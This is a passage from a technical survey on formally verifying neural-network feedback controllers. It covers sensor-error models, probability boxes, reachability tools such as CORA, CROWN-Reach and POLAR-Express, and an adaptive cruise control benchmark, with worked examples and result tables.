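where ∇V is the gradient of V. This is the lowest rate at which the value can change along the system's motion. The minimum is hard to find exactly when π is a neural network. RoVer-CoRe therefore uses α,β-CROWN to compute an interval that contains every command the network could give for x + e, then minimizes over that interval. The interval may include impossible commands, but these can only lower the minimum and enlarge the unsafe set, so the method remains sound.

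In the first experiment, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must stay within 10 m of the runway's centerline for 20 seconds. A vision network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The formula is simple enough that Lin and colleagues could compute H exactly. They took the error limits from the vision network's errors on simulated test images. With limits covering up to 99.68% of those errors, the aircraft was provably safe from its starting point. With 99.7% coverage, the original controller was unsafe, but some other settings of the formula were safe. The analysis also showed why some settings fail. For example, one controller corrected the aircraft's sideways position so strongly that a misjudged position could send the aircraft off the runway.

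The second experiment is a rover driving at night at 1 m/s. For every second since the rover last switched on its headlights, its position error can grow by 0.1 m in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians. Lin and colleagues tested a model predictive controller stored on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate it. For the network, α,β-CROWN computed command intervals at 100 million combinations of state and time in about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. Solving for V took another 20 seconds.

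The network's unsafe set was larger than the original controller's, partly because the network imitates that controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose. For the original controller, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state, but these missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. The values also show how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so it can switch on its lights only when necessary.

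In a simpler test with one obstacle and constant error limits, Lin and colleagues compared their method with the star-set tool NNV 2.0 on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table gives the volume of the computed unsafe set, so smaller is better.

| Time horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
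| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The ratio grows because NNV encloses the set of states in a box after every step, and each box includes some unreachable states that carry over into the next step. Without this boxing, the ratio at one second fell to 2.04, but longer horizons became impractical.

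The comparison changes the network bounds, the treatment of the plant and the hardware all at once. A grid solution also has some numerical error, which NNV's sets are designed to enclose. RoVer-CoRe's advantage is probably real, but the ratios don't measure how much of it comes from better command bounds.

The grid also limits how far the method scales. Both case studies have three state variables, with 100 grid points per variable, so each additional state variable multiplies the work by 100. Lin and colleagues leave larger systems to future work and suggest learned approximations of V.

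Control barrier functions avoid the grid by using one function whose value must stay positive for the system to remain safe. Measurement-robust versions require this condition to hold for every state consistent with the sensor reading. Lin and colleagues note that such a function may not exist if the measurement errors are large.

### Probability boxes

A set treats all the errors inside it alike, whether they occur in every second reading or once a year. A probability distribution can tell these apart, but engineers rarely know the exact distribution. A probability box, or p-box, is a compromise. It consists of two functions, F_low and F_high, and contains every distribution that satisfies

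F_low(v) ≤ P(X ≤ v) ≤ F_high(v) for every v

If the two functions are equal, the distribution is known exactly. If we know only that X lies between −1 and 1, F_low stays at 0 until v reaches 1 and F_high jumps to 1 at v = −1, so the two functions give the same information as an interval. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda give an example between these extremes in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a normal distribution whose mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1. This would suit a sensor with well-understood noise and an unknown constant offset.

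To bound the probability of an event, the method replaces each p-box with a list of intervals and their probabilities. Each combination of intervals, one per input, forms a box. If the inputs are independent, the box's probability is the product of its intervals' probabilities. The method then bounds the network's output on every box. The total probability of the boxes on which the event must happen is a lower bound on the event's probability, and adding the probability of the boxes on which it might happen gives an upper bound.

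Goubault and colleagues test this on a network whose second output is the same sum r1 + r2 as in the running example. The inputs are independent and uniform, with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The sum reaches 2 only if x1 is at least 1, so the true probability is 0.25. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four boxes with probability 0.25 each. The output can't reach 2 on the two boxes where x1 is negative, but it may on the other two, so we can only conclude that the probability is between 0 and 0.5.

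| Pieces per input | Intervals kept separately for each neuron | One zonotope per box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.25, 0.251] |

The middle column stays wide however finely we cut the inputs, because of the dependency problem of interval arithmetic.

The zonotope version also works on ACAS Xu networks, but its bounds are loose for rare events. For one network, Goubault and colleagues cut the five-dimensional input space into 600,000 boxes and proved in 46 seconds that the first score has at most a 0.02 probability of being the highest. ProbStar, which adds probabilities to star sets, used exact sets to estimate the same probability at 0.000019, about a thousandth of that bound. This took 1,424 seconds on a different computer, and ProbStar doesn't guarantee its final probability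 calculation.

Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, address this looseness by propagating samples instead of sets through the network. Because a p-box contains infinitely many distributions, they cover it with a finite collection such that every permitted distribution is close to some member. They prove error bounds that apply when the covering is dense enough.

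On ACAS Xu, they used the method as a verifier and a partial check on the set-based bounds. If a permitted distribution gives a probability close to the guaranteed upper bound, that bound is nearly tight. If no sampled distribution does, the bound may be loose, or the samples may have missed the worst distribution.

When the input distribution is known exactly, branch and bound can also calculate probabilities. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on neurons' signs, as in the previous section, and uses linear bounds to bound the probability in each case. The method is sound and complete for feedforward ReLU networks.

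### Bounds that are probably correct

The interval [0.25, 0.26] is a guaranteed bound on a probability. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) instead computes ordinary output bounds that have a small chance of being wrong. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs, records each neuron's smallest and largest pre-activation, and uses these values as l and u in the linear relaxations. Sampled ranges can't be wider than the true ones, so the relaxation triangles are smaller.

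The basic guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The probability that n random samples all miss the fraction 1 − R of inputs that give the lowest values is R^n. With R = 0.99 and n = 459, this probability is just under 1%, so after 459 samples we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the inputs give a value below the sampled minimum.

This does not limit how far below the minimum those values might be. Marzari and colleagues add bounds on the size of the error using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. These bounds also hold only with high probability.

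On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified, with at least 99% confidence, input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case methods. They were also up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those certified by two earlier probabilistic methods. In the first comparison, the worst-case methods give a stronger guarantee than PT-LiRPA does, and Marzari and colleagues present PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal verification.

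As in ordinary testing, limits estimated from samples tend to be too narrow. In the running example, the largest of 459 random outputs will typically be about 1.99, which would support the false claim that the output never exceeds 1.995.

The probability in a p-box describes how often sensor errors occur, while the probability in PT-LiRPA describes how likely the verifier's random samples were to produce a wrong bound. A confidence of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the controller will behave correctly 99% of the time. If the bound is wrong, the controller will exceed it whenever it receives an input that the samples missed, and such inputs may be common in operation.

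### Errors that depend on the state

The accuracy of cameras and laser sensors usually varies with the situation. A single error limit for all states must cover the state with the largest error, which makes the analysis too pessimistic everywhere else. For example, if the error in x1 is at most 10% of x1, a limit of 0.1 is right at x1 = 1 but five times too large at x1 = 0.2.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and estimates a separate error limit for each. This suits input splitting because the verifier can use a different limit in each box. The case studies are a simulated car that must climb a hill using camera images and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

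An additive error may also describe a vision system's failures poorly, since a shadow could cause a large error in one position and none in another. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the error box with a network that generates observations from the state and some extra variables, which stand for everything else that affects the view. The verifier bounds the observations over all permitted values of these variables, then the commands, then the next states. This allows the errors to depend on the state in complicated ways, but the proof applies to the real camera only if the generated observations include every observation the camera could produce.

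### Errors that persist

Set-based methods usually let the error take any permitted value at every step, regardless of its earlier values. The result is therefore sound however the errors are correlated over time, including when a sensor has a constant offset. But the analysis also covers many error sequences that such a sensor can't produce.

In the running example, if both neurons are active for two consecutive readings, a constant offset changes both commands by 2·e1, so their difference is unaffected. If the error can instead change between readings, the difference can be off by as much as 0.4.

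A verifier can avoid this by treating the offset as one unknown input shared by all steps. This adds only a few variables in set-based methods, but in RoVer-CoRe it would add a grid dimension for each offset. Going from three dimensions to six would require a million times as many grid points.

When input uncertainty is modeled with probabilities, a wrong assumption about correlation can make the result unsafe. Suppose a crash requires ten bad readings in a row, and each reading has a 10% chance of being bad. The probability of ten bad readings in a row is one in ten billion if the readings are independent, but 10% if the sensor is either good or bad for the whole trip.

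When the dependence is unknown, we can still bound the probability that two events with probabilities a and b both happen:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

These bounds are often wide. In one example by Goubault and colleagues, the upper bound on a probability is 0.2 when the inputs are independent and 0.59 when their dependence is unknown.

Engineers often know something about the dependence, for example that two errors tend to have the same sign. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) shows how to use such partial knowledge. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. The method propagates lower and upper bounds on the copula through each layer, together with intervals for the individual probabilities.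 The final probability bounds hold for every distribution and every form of dependence that fits these limits.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the method has no implementation yet. For now, when independence is doubtful, the practical choice is to assume unknown dependence.

### Limits estimated from data

Perception systems rarely come with a guaranteed error limit, so engineers estimate one from test data. Conformal prediction, a common method, sorts the errors measured on data not used in training and takes one of the largest as the limit. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the measured ones, it stays within the limit with at least the chosen probability. A 99% limit requires at least 99 measurements, and separate limits for different regions require that many in each region.

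The chosen probability usually applies to one reading, but a proof about a whole trip needs every error to stay within the limits. In the taxiing experiment, the limits covered 99.68% of the test errors. If the aircraft used ten images per second for 20 seconds and the errors were independent, the probability that all 200 errors stayed within the limits would be only about 53%. The aircraft might still be safe if one error exceeded the limits, but the proof would no longer apply.

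Without assuming that errors are independent, we can be 99% sure that all 200 images stay within the limits only if each limit covers 99.995% of errors. The original taxiing controller already failed the analysis at 99.7%. One could instead record the largest error in each complete test run and estimate the limit from those values. The probability would then apply to a whole run, but a 99% limit requires at least 99 runs.

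## From output bounds to the behaviour of the closed loop

A bound on the network's output covers a single command, but a car's safety depends on a sequence of commands. Reachability analysis covers the whole sequence by computing, for each time, a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in.

### One control period at a time

Most controllers read their sensors at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. The analysis follows the same cycle. It starts from a set of possible states and adds the possible sensor errors to get the network's input set. Any of the bounding methods described earlier then gives a set that contains every possible command. The tool solves the plant's equations of motion for all these states and commands together, encloses the results in a new set of states, and repeats the cycle from that set.

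A robot could hit an obstacle between two readings, so the tool also has to cover the time in between. It computes flowpipes, sets that each contain every state the plant passes through during a short time span. If no flowpipe overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe over the whole horizon. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tool checks that the entire set of states lies inside the goal at the required time.

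For most plants, the plant calculation has to be an overapproximation too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *POLAR-Express* that no algorithm can decide for every nonlinear system whether it can reach a given state.

### Treating the state and the command as independent

Each new set is the starting point for the next control period, so any surplus carries over. How fast the surplus grows depends largely on whether the tool tracks how the command depends on the state.

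Take a plant with one state, x, and a controller with one neuron. The next state is

x − 0.5·max(0, x + e)

where x starts in [1, 2] and the sensor error e lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The reading x + e lies in [0.9, 2.1], so the neuron is active and its output has the same range. Half of the output lies in [0.45, 1.05]. If we subtract this interval from [1, 2] as though the two were unrelated, the next state lies in

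[1 − 1.05, 2 − 0.45] = [−0.05, 1.55]

The lower end combines a state of 1 with the command for a reading of 2.1. That can't happen, because the reading is never off by more than 0.1. If we keep the formula for the command instead of its range, the next state is

x − 0.5·(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

which lies in [0.45, 1.05]. This is the exact range. The bound on the command was exact in both calculations, so a tighter network verifier would not have helped. All of the surplus came from the subtraction.

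The gap widens if we repeat the calculation, with a new sensor error at each step.

| Step | State and command as separate intervals | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [−0.05, 1.55] | [0.45, 1.05] |
| 2 | [−0.875, 1.55] | [0.175, 0.575] |
| 3 | [−1.7, 1.55] | [0.0375, 0.3375] |

While the neuron is active, computing with separate intervals turns a set of width w into one of width 1.5w + 0.1, whereas the true width becomes 0.5w + 0.1. The controller is bringing the state toward zero, but the computed intervals can't be used to rule out that the state is moving away. Real tools can have a similar problem. Sasaki and colleagues report that on a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs looked stable while the sets computed by CORA grew explosively, so the result was "unknown".

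Keeping the dependence also helps when the neuron is unstable. This happens in the fourth step, where the reading ranges from −0.0625 to 0.4375. If the state starts in the last set in the right-hand column, the exact range of the next state is [−0.031, 0.219]. CROWN's linear bounds give [−0.05, 0.219], while separate intervals give [−0.181, 0.338].

### The wrapping effect

A tool can also lose the relations between state variables. Suppose a plant has two state variables and rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. A square of starting states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps, every state is back where it started. But if the tool replaces the set of states with such a box after each step, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

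This growth, known as the wrapping effect, was the main reason NNV's unsafe sets grew faster than RoVer-CoRe's in the rover experiment described earlier.

Wang and colleagues describe a simple remedy for linear maps in the POLAR-Express paper. We keep the original box, multiply the matrices of all the steps together, and apply the product once at the end, instead of drawing a new box after every step. In the example, the eight rotations multiply to the identity matrix, so the result is exact. POLAR-Express does the same inside the network. It stores each layer's error interval together with the matrix that later layers apply to it, and computes the combined range only after the last layer. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

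### Taylor models

Most plants are nonlinear, so matrices alone are not enough. A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus a remainder interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial's variables usually stand for the initial state and time, so the model records how the current state depends on the initial one.

In the one-neuron example, we can write the initial state as 1.5 + 0.5s, with s between −1 and 1. After one step, the state is

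0.75 + 0.25s + [−0.05, 0.05]

The remainder covers the sensor error. In the next step, this expression replaces x both in the state and in the network's input, so the terms with s combine correctly. But ordinary interval arithmetic treats the remainder's two appearances as unrelated, so the new remainder is ±0.125 when ±0.075 would be enough. Tools are therefore designed to keep remainders small or to give important sources of error their own variables.

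POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. It bounds an unstable ReLU from above with a Bernstein polynomial. The gap between the polynomial and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, so lowering the polynomial by that gap gives a valid lower bound. For the earlier Bernstein quadratic, (z + 2)²/8 on [−2, 2], the gap is 0.5, so ReLU lies within 0.25 of (z + 2)²/8 − 0.25. An earlier version, POLAR, estimated the gap from sample points and added a safety margin. On one ReLU benchmark, computing the gap at z = 0 instead gave tighter sets and cut the running time from 7.1 seconds to 1.8.

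CROWN-Reach instead computes linear bounds on the command with CROWN and substitutes them into the plant's Taylor models, supplied by the tool Flow*. Shen and Chou explain that this combination helps because linear Taylor models propagated forward through a network accumulate more overapproximation error than CROWN's backward passes do, and higher-degree polynomials take too long on large networks. Their tool, DiffReach, combines the same two techniques but limits the polynomials to linear terms and, optionally, products of those terms with time. Every set then takes the same amount of memory, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

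Wang and colleagues tested the effect of passing on only the range of the command by connecting α,β-CROWN to Flow* with plain intervals and running the combination on 29 problems. It proved none of them and found violations in two. POLAR-Express proved 25 and found violations in the other four.

CROWN-Reach uses the same bounding technique and plant tool, but passes linear formulas between them instead of intervals. In the 2026 ARCH competition it settled 21 of 22 problems. One of them, a cart stabilized by a rotating weight (TORA), was also in the older test in almost the same form. With a sigmoid controller, the interval version had returned "unknown" after 218 seconds, while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 7 seconds. The two tests ran on different computers, but faster hardware can turn an "unknown" into a proof only if the tool uses the extra time to tighten its bounds.

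The other results in that older comparison are out of date. For example, CORA's analysis of a quadrotor with 12 state variables failed after 20 steps, but in 2026 CORA completed the proof for a closely related problem in 33 seconds.

Splitting the set of initial states also reduces the surplus. In the 2026 competition, the TORA problem with a ReLU controller required the system to stay inside a safe box for 20 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 12 parts and finished in 2.9 seconds. JuliaReach, which Wang and colleagues classify as a tool that passes on ranges, needed 240 parts and 66 seconds. JuliaReach analyzed its parts one after another, so the number of parts is a fairer comparison than the time.

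### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA keeps the dependence by using polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with powers and products of the error terms. They can therefore describe curved sets, such as the piece of a parabola formed by the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1, which no ordinary zonotope matches exactly. Products are useful for plants such as a wheeled robot, whose sideways speed depends on its speed and heading.

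Adding and multiplying polynomial zonotopes is exact. A tool overapproximates when it simplifies a set that has too many terms, or when it replaces a non-polynomial function, such as a cosine or an activation function, with a polynomial and an error bound. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near the center of the set but can be inaccurate at the edges.

In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar replaced the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole range, in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. For the sigmoid, a smooth activation function that rises from 0 to 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by up to 3.46 on the range from −4 to 4, while a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is wrong by at most 0.00044. A higher degree makes the Taylor polynomial worse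 on this range, because the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 converges only up to a distance of π.

Xie and Alanwar compared the two versions on oscillators over 100 steps, keeping the rest of the method the same. On two of them, with suitably wide initial sets, the Taylor version's sets blew up, at step 17 on one and step 21 on the other, and the result was "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved both specifications.

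On TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both verified the published problem, and their sets agreed to eight digits. They differed only for much larger initial sets. The Taylor version completed the analysis for initial boxes up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version for boxes up to 102 times as wide. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev.

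Changing the polynomials made no difference on the ReLU controller they tested. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it lacks the smoothness that makes Chebyshev polynomials so accurate for the sigmoid. Chebyshev polynomials could still help in a system with a ReLU controller if the plant's equations contain functions such as 1/(1 + x²).

Better polynomials do not remove the wrapping effect either. At high degrees, both versions failed at about the same width of the initial set on one family of oscillators, even though the true reachable sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. Xie and Alanwar traced this to the boxes their method draws after each step.

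### Several steps in one calculation

Another way to avoid intermediate boxes is to analyze several steps as one optimization problem. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReLU controllers with nonlinear plants, using a method called OvertPoly. The method encloses each function of one variable, such as a cosine, between piecewise-linear bounds, then combines these bounds to cover the plant's full equations. A solver can handle the resulting mixed-integer constraints together with the network's exact encoding.

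In the one-step version, the solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable after one step. These values form a box, which is the starting set for the next step. The multi-step version includes two or more steps in the same program. Each intermediate state is a variable that must satisfy all the constraints, and the tool computes a box only at the end. In the rotation example, analyzing all eight steps together would return the original square.

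The program needs a new copy of the plant and the network for every step, so long horizons are hard to solve as a single program. OvertPoly leaves out parts of the model that can't affect the state variable in question. One can also run the one-step version first and use its boxes to limit the intermediate states when solving the longer program. For long horizons, a practical compromise is to compute a box about every ten steps.

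### Working backward from the goal

The analysis can also run backward from the goal or the unsafe region. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines this backward analysis with forward analysis from the initial states.

In the one-neuron example, suppose the goal is a state of at most 0.6 after two steps. We can work backward from this goal. If the state before the second step is at most 1.1, the next state is at most 0.6 whatever the sensor error. If it is between 1.1 and 1.3, the outcome depends on the error. The first step takes the initial interval [1, 2] to [0.45, 1.05], which lies below 1.1, so the system always reaches the goal.

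FABRIC computes different backward sets for goals and unsafe regions. For a goal, the backward set must contain only states that are certain to reach the goal, though it may omit some of them. The forward set must lie inside this backward set. For an unsafe region, the backward set must contain every state that might enter the region, though it may include others. The forward set must not touch this backward set.

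FABRIC finds the states that might enter an unsafe region without inverting the network. The solver computes the smallest and largest value of each state variable among all states whose next state could lie in the region, and these values define a box. The first box is usually loose, because the bounds on the plant have to hold over the system's whole operating range. The method therefore recomputes those bounds on the box, solves again, and repeats this until the box stops shrinking much. On a problem with a rotating body and six state variables, this reduced the volume of the set about 200-fold.

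To find states that reach a goal, the most successful version samples points from such a box and keeps those that do. It then fits a smaller box among them and runs a forward analysis to confirm that every state in the smaller box reaches the goal.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, for which they used OvertPoly. The table shows times in seconds for the largest of the three ReLU controllers they trained for each problem.

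| Problem | Forward only, both specifications | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe region | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control (the rotating body) | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC checked a single specification four to eight times as fast as a forward run. A forward run can check the goal and the unsafe region together, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so FABRIC was two to four times as fast in total. On the other problems, FABRIC took longer overall.

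In the unicycle problem, the analysis ran backward for only the last three of the 50 steps. Such a large time saving from so few steps suggests that the end of the horizon takes up most of the time in forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating that choice to future work.

### Training on sets

All these methods take the controller as given. The navigation task in the 2026 ARCH competition shows how much training it differently can help. A robot starts somewhere in a square 0.2 units wide, must avoid an obstacle, and must be inside a goal region after six seconds. The competition provides two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output.

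One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The other was trained with a method that represents the uncertainty around each state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set. This method favors networks whose outputs stay close together when their inputs do, which makes the outputs easier to bound.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
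|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 parts | 22.5 s, 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the controller trained on sets, and CROWN-Reach was six times as fast. A fourth tool, immrax, also proved the specification only for the controller trained on sets, although it modelled the controller as updating continuously.

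Training on sets made the proof much easier, and with JuliaReach it made the proof possible. The comparison doesn't show that this training made the robot safer, because both controllers satisfy the specification. With only one pair of networks, the exact factors are weak evidence about other controllers, but the direction of the effect matches the image classifiers discussed earlier, where training also brought simple bounds much closer to the true values.

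DiffReach's reachable-set calculation is differentiable, so training can directly penalize the size of the computed sets and adjust the weights by gradient steps. Shen and Chou start with short horizons and small uncertainties and increase both as training proceeds.

### Frequent control steps

A controller that acts more often usually stabilises a system better, but it can be harder to verify. In the competition's cart-pole problem, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds. The specification covers ten seconds, or 500 control steps, compared with 30 in the navigation task. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown", and CORA found a proof only for a smaller initial set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent steps may make the computed sets more conservative.

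The rotation example shows how this can happen. If a plant turns its state by 45 degrees in one step, the new box is 1.41 times as wide as the old one. If it makes the same turn in five steps of 9 degrees, the final box is 1.96 times as wide, because the tool draws a new box after each step and each one adds width.

The cart-pole specification also allows very little surplus. The cart's position and the pole's angle can start up to 0.1 from zero, and both must be within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on. If the loop shrinks these deviations a hundredfold over the first 400 steps at a steady rate, each step shrinks them by only about 1.1%. Surplus from earlier steps therefore fades slowly, and a fixed amount added at every step builds up to about 87 times that amount. The permitted range is 0.002 wide, so each step can add no more than about 0.00002. In the one-neuron example, where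 each step halves the old surplus, the total never exceeds twice what a single step adds.

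## Verifying an adaptive cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it comes too close to the car ahead. It was one of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH competition. It was easier for the tools than the cart-pole problem, and all four took only a few seconds to verify it. However, the proof covers only five seconds of driving, which is not enough for a real car.

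### Two cars on a straight road

Sasaki and colleagues describe each car by its position x, speed v and acceleration a, which makes six state variables. Writing x′ for the rate at which x changes, both cars obey

x′ = v

v′ = a

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

Here c is the commanded acceleration, and the last term is air drag. The car's actual acceleration approaches c gradually, with the difference between them halving about every 0.35 seconds.

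The lead car brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². The network controls the car behind it, the ego car, and computes a new command every 0.1 seconds. It is the network from the first section with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Two of its five inputs, the set speed (30 m/s) and the desired time gap (1.4 s), are constant, so only the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and the relative speed (the lead car's speed minus the ego car's) vary.

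| | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Initial position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Initial speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Initial acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Command | −2 m/s² throughout | From the network, every 0.1 s |

The initial gap is smallest when the lead car starts at 90 m and the ego car at 11 m, and largest when they start at 110 m and 10 m. It therefore lies between 79 and 100 m. The specification is that for five seconds

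gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 · (ego car's speed)

At the start, the right side is between 10 + 1.4·30 = 52 m and 10 + 1.4·30.2 = 52.28 m, so the ego car has at least 26.72 m to spare. The specification is much stricter than a check for collisions, which is how Sasaki and colleagues introduce the problem. Two cars traveling at 30 m/s with 50 m between them would violate the specification.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) treats the same problem in discrete time. A fixed affine layer in front of the network computes the gap and the relative speed from the state. If a tool instead gave the network a box of inputs, with the ego car's speed in [30, 30.2] and the relative speed in [1.8, 2.2], it would lose the fact that a faster ego car means a lower relative speed.

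Akinwande and colleagues also use a discrete version, with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Each step adds 0.1 times the current rate of change to the state, so this version only approximates the car's continuous motion.

### How much room the specification leaves

We can estimate how good the controller has to be without looking at the network. If the lead car starts at 32 m/s and brakes for five seconds, it slows by about 9 m/s and covers about 139 m. An ego car that held its speed at 30.2 m/s would cover 151 m in that time. If it started 79 m behind, it would end about 67 m behind, nearly 15 m more than the specification requires.

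Even gentle acceleration would be acceptable. A constant command c changes the ego car's speed by about 4.5·c and its position by about 10.25·c over the five seconds. Together these reduce the margin by

10.25·c + 1.4·4.5·c ≈ 16.5·c

so the specification holds for any constant command up to about 0.9 m/s². A higher command always makes the ego car both faster and closer, so the same is true of any sequence of commands that never exceeds 0.9. A tool could prove the benchmark by showing only that the network stays below this limit for every reading it could receive during those five seconds.

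The plant adds few difficulties. Its only nonlinear term is the drag, which slows a car at these speeds by about 0.05 m/s².

| Tool | Time | When the command changes |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.176 s | Every 0.1 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.920 s | Every 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.492 s | Every 0.1 s |
| immrax | 0.120 s | Continuously |

All four tools ran on the same hardware, but immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, so it solved a different problem and its time can't be compared with theirs. JuliaReach was about six times as fast as CORA and CROWN-Reach. It used polynomials that were only linear in the initial state, which would be too crude for many other plants.

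The tools' plots show two bands over time, one for the gap and one for the required gap, and the proof succeeds because the bands never overlap. Comparing the bands ignores the fact that the ego car's speed affects both. This would matter if the margin were a few centimeters, but the margin here is large enough that the proof still succeeds. The large margin also makes the benchmark a poor test of which tool computes the tightest sets.

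### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Earlier studies used easier versions of the problem. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used a network with three layers of 20 neurons and let the lead car's initial position vary by only 1 m, compared with 20 m in the current benchmark. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) kept the network with five layers of 20 neurons. To avoid analyzing that network at every step, the paper substituted one with two layers of five neurons and accounted for the difference between the two networks.

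To bound this difference, they build one large network that runs both controllers side by side on the same input. The smaller controller has fewer layers, so extra layers pass its values on unchanged until the larger one has finished. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. Any method that bounds a network's output can then bound the difference over the whole input set:

|large(x) − small(x)| ≤ ρ for every x in the input set

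For the cruise controller, ρ was 1.0234. Bounding the difference takes one calculation, done beforehand. In each control period, the tool then bounds only the small network. If its command lies in [l, h], the original network's command must lie in

[l − ρ, h + ρ]

The tool passes this wider interval to the plant calculation, so the resulting set of states also includes every state the original controller can reach. This holds only while the network's inputs stay inside the set for which ρ was computed.

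Xiang and Shao's own formula widens the interval by ρ/2 on each side, which is not enough under their definition of ρ. Suppose the small network's command is exactly 0 and the original's is 1.0234. The difference is within the limit, but the widened interval ends at 0.5117 and leaves out the original network's command. Their plot shows the new set of states surrounding the one computed with the original network, which is reassuring for this run, but the proof requires widening the interval by the full ρ on each side.

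The smaller network cut the time to compute the reachable set from 12.355 seconds to 1.099. The analysis covered three seconds of driving with a control period of 0.01 seconds. That is 300 periods, six times as many as in the ARCH benchmark, so there were more periods in which the smaller network could save time.

The saving makes the bounds looser. If the command is too high by 1.0234 m/s² throughout, the margin shrinks by about 7 m in three seconds. Over the five seconds of the ARCH benchmark, it would shrink by about 17 m, more than the 15 m that a car holding its speed has to spare. Current tools prove the benchmark in at most a few seconds, so there is little reason to accept looser bounds for a network of 100 neurons. The idea is more useful for a large network that must be bounded many times.

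### Properties of the network alone

The plant calculation can be avoided altogether by checking only what the network does with each input. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained three ReLU networks to imitate a cruise-control function similar to those in real cars. The networks received the car's speed, the relative speed and the gap. Demarchi and colleagues then tested three properties:

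- The command always lies between −3 and 1 m/s².
- The car doesn't accelerate when the gap is at least 20 m shorter than the safe distance.
- The car doesn't brake when the gap is at least 20 m longer than the safe distance.

All three networks satisfied the first property, and an overapproximation was enough to prove it. Only one network satisfied the second. For that network, the overapproximation and a mixed method that treated one or two neurons exactly were both too loose to prove the property. The exact method proved it in 10.7 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for the inconclusive overapproximation. The third property also held for only one network, and treating a single neuron exactly was enough to prove it. Without the 20 m tolerance, all three networks violated both distance properties.

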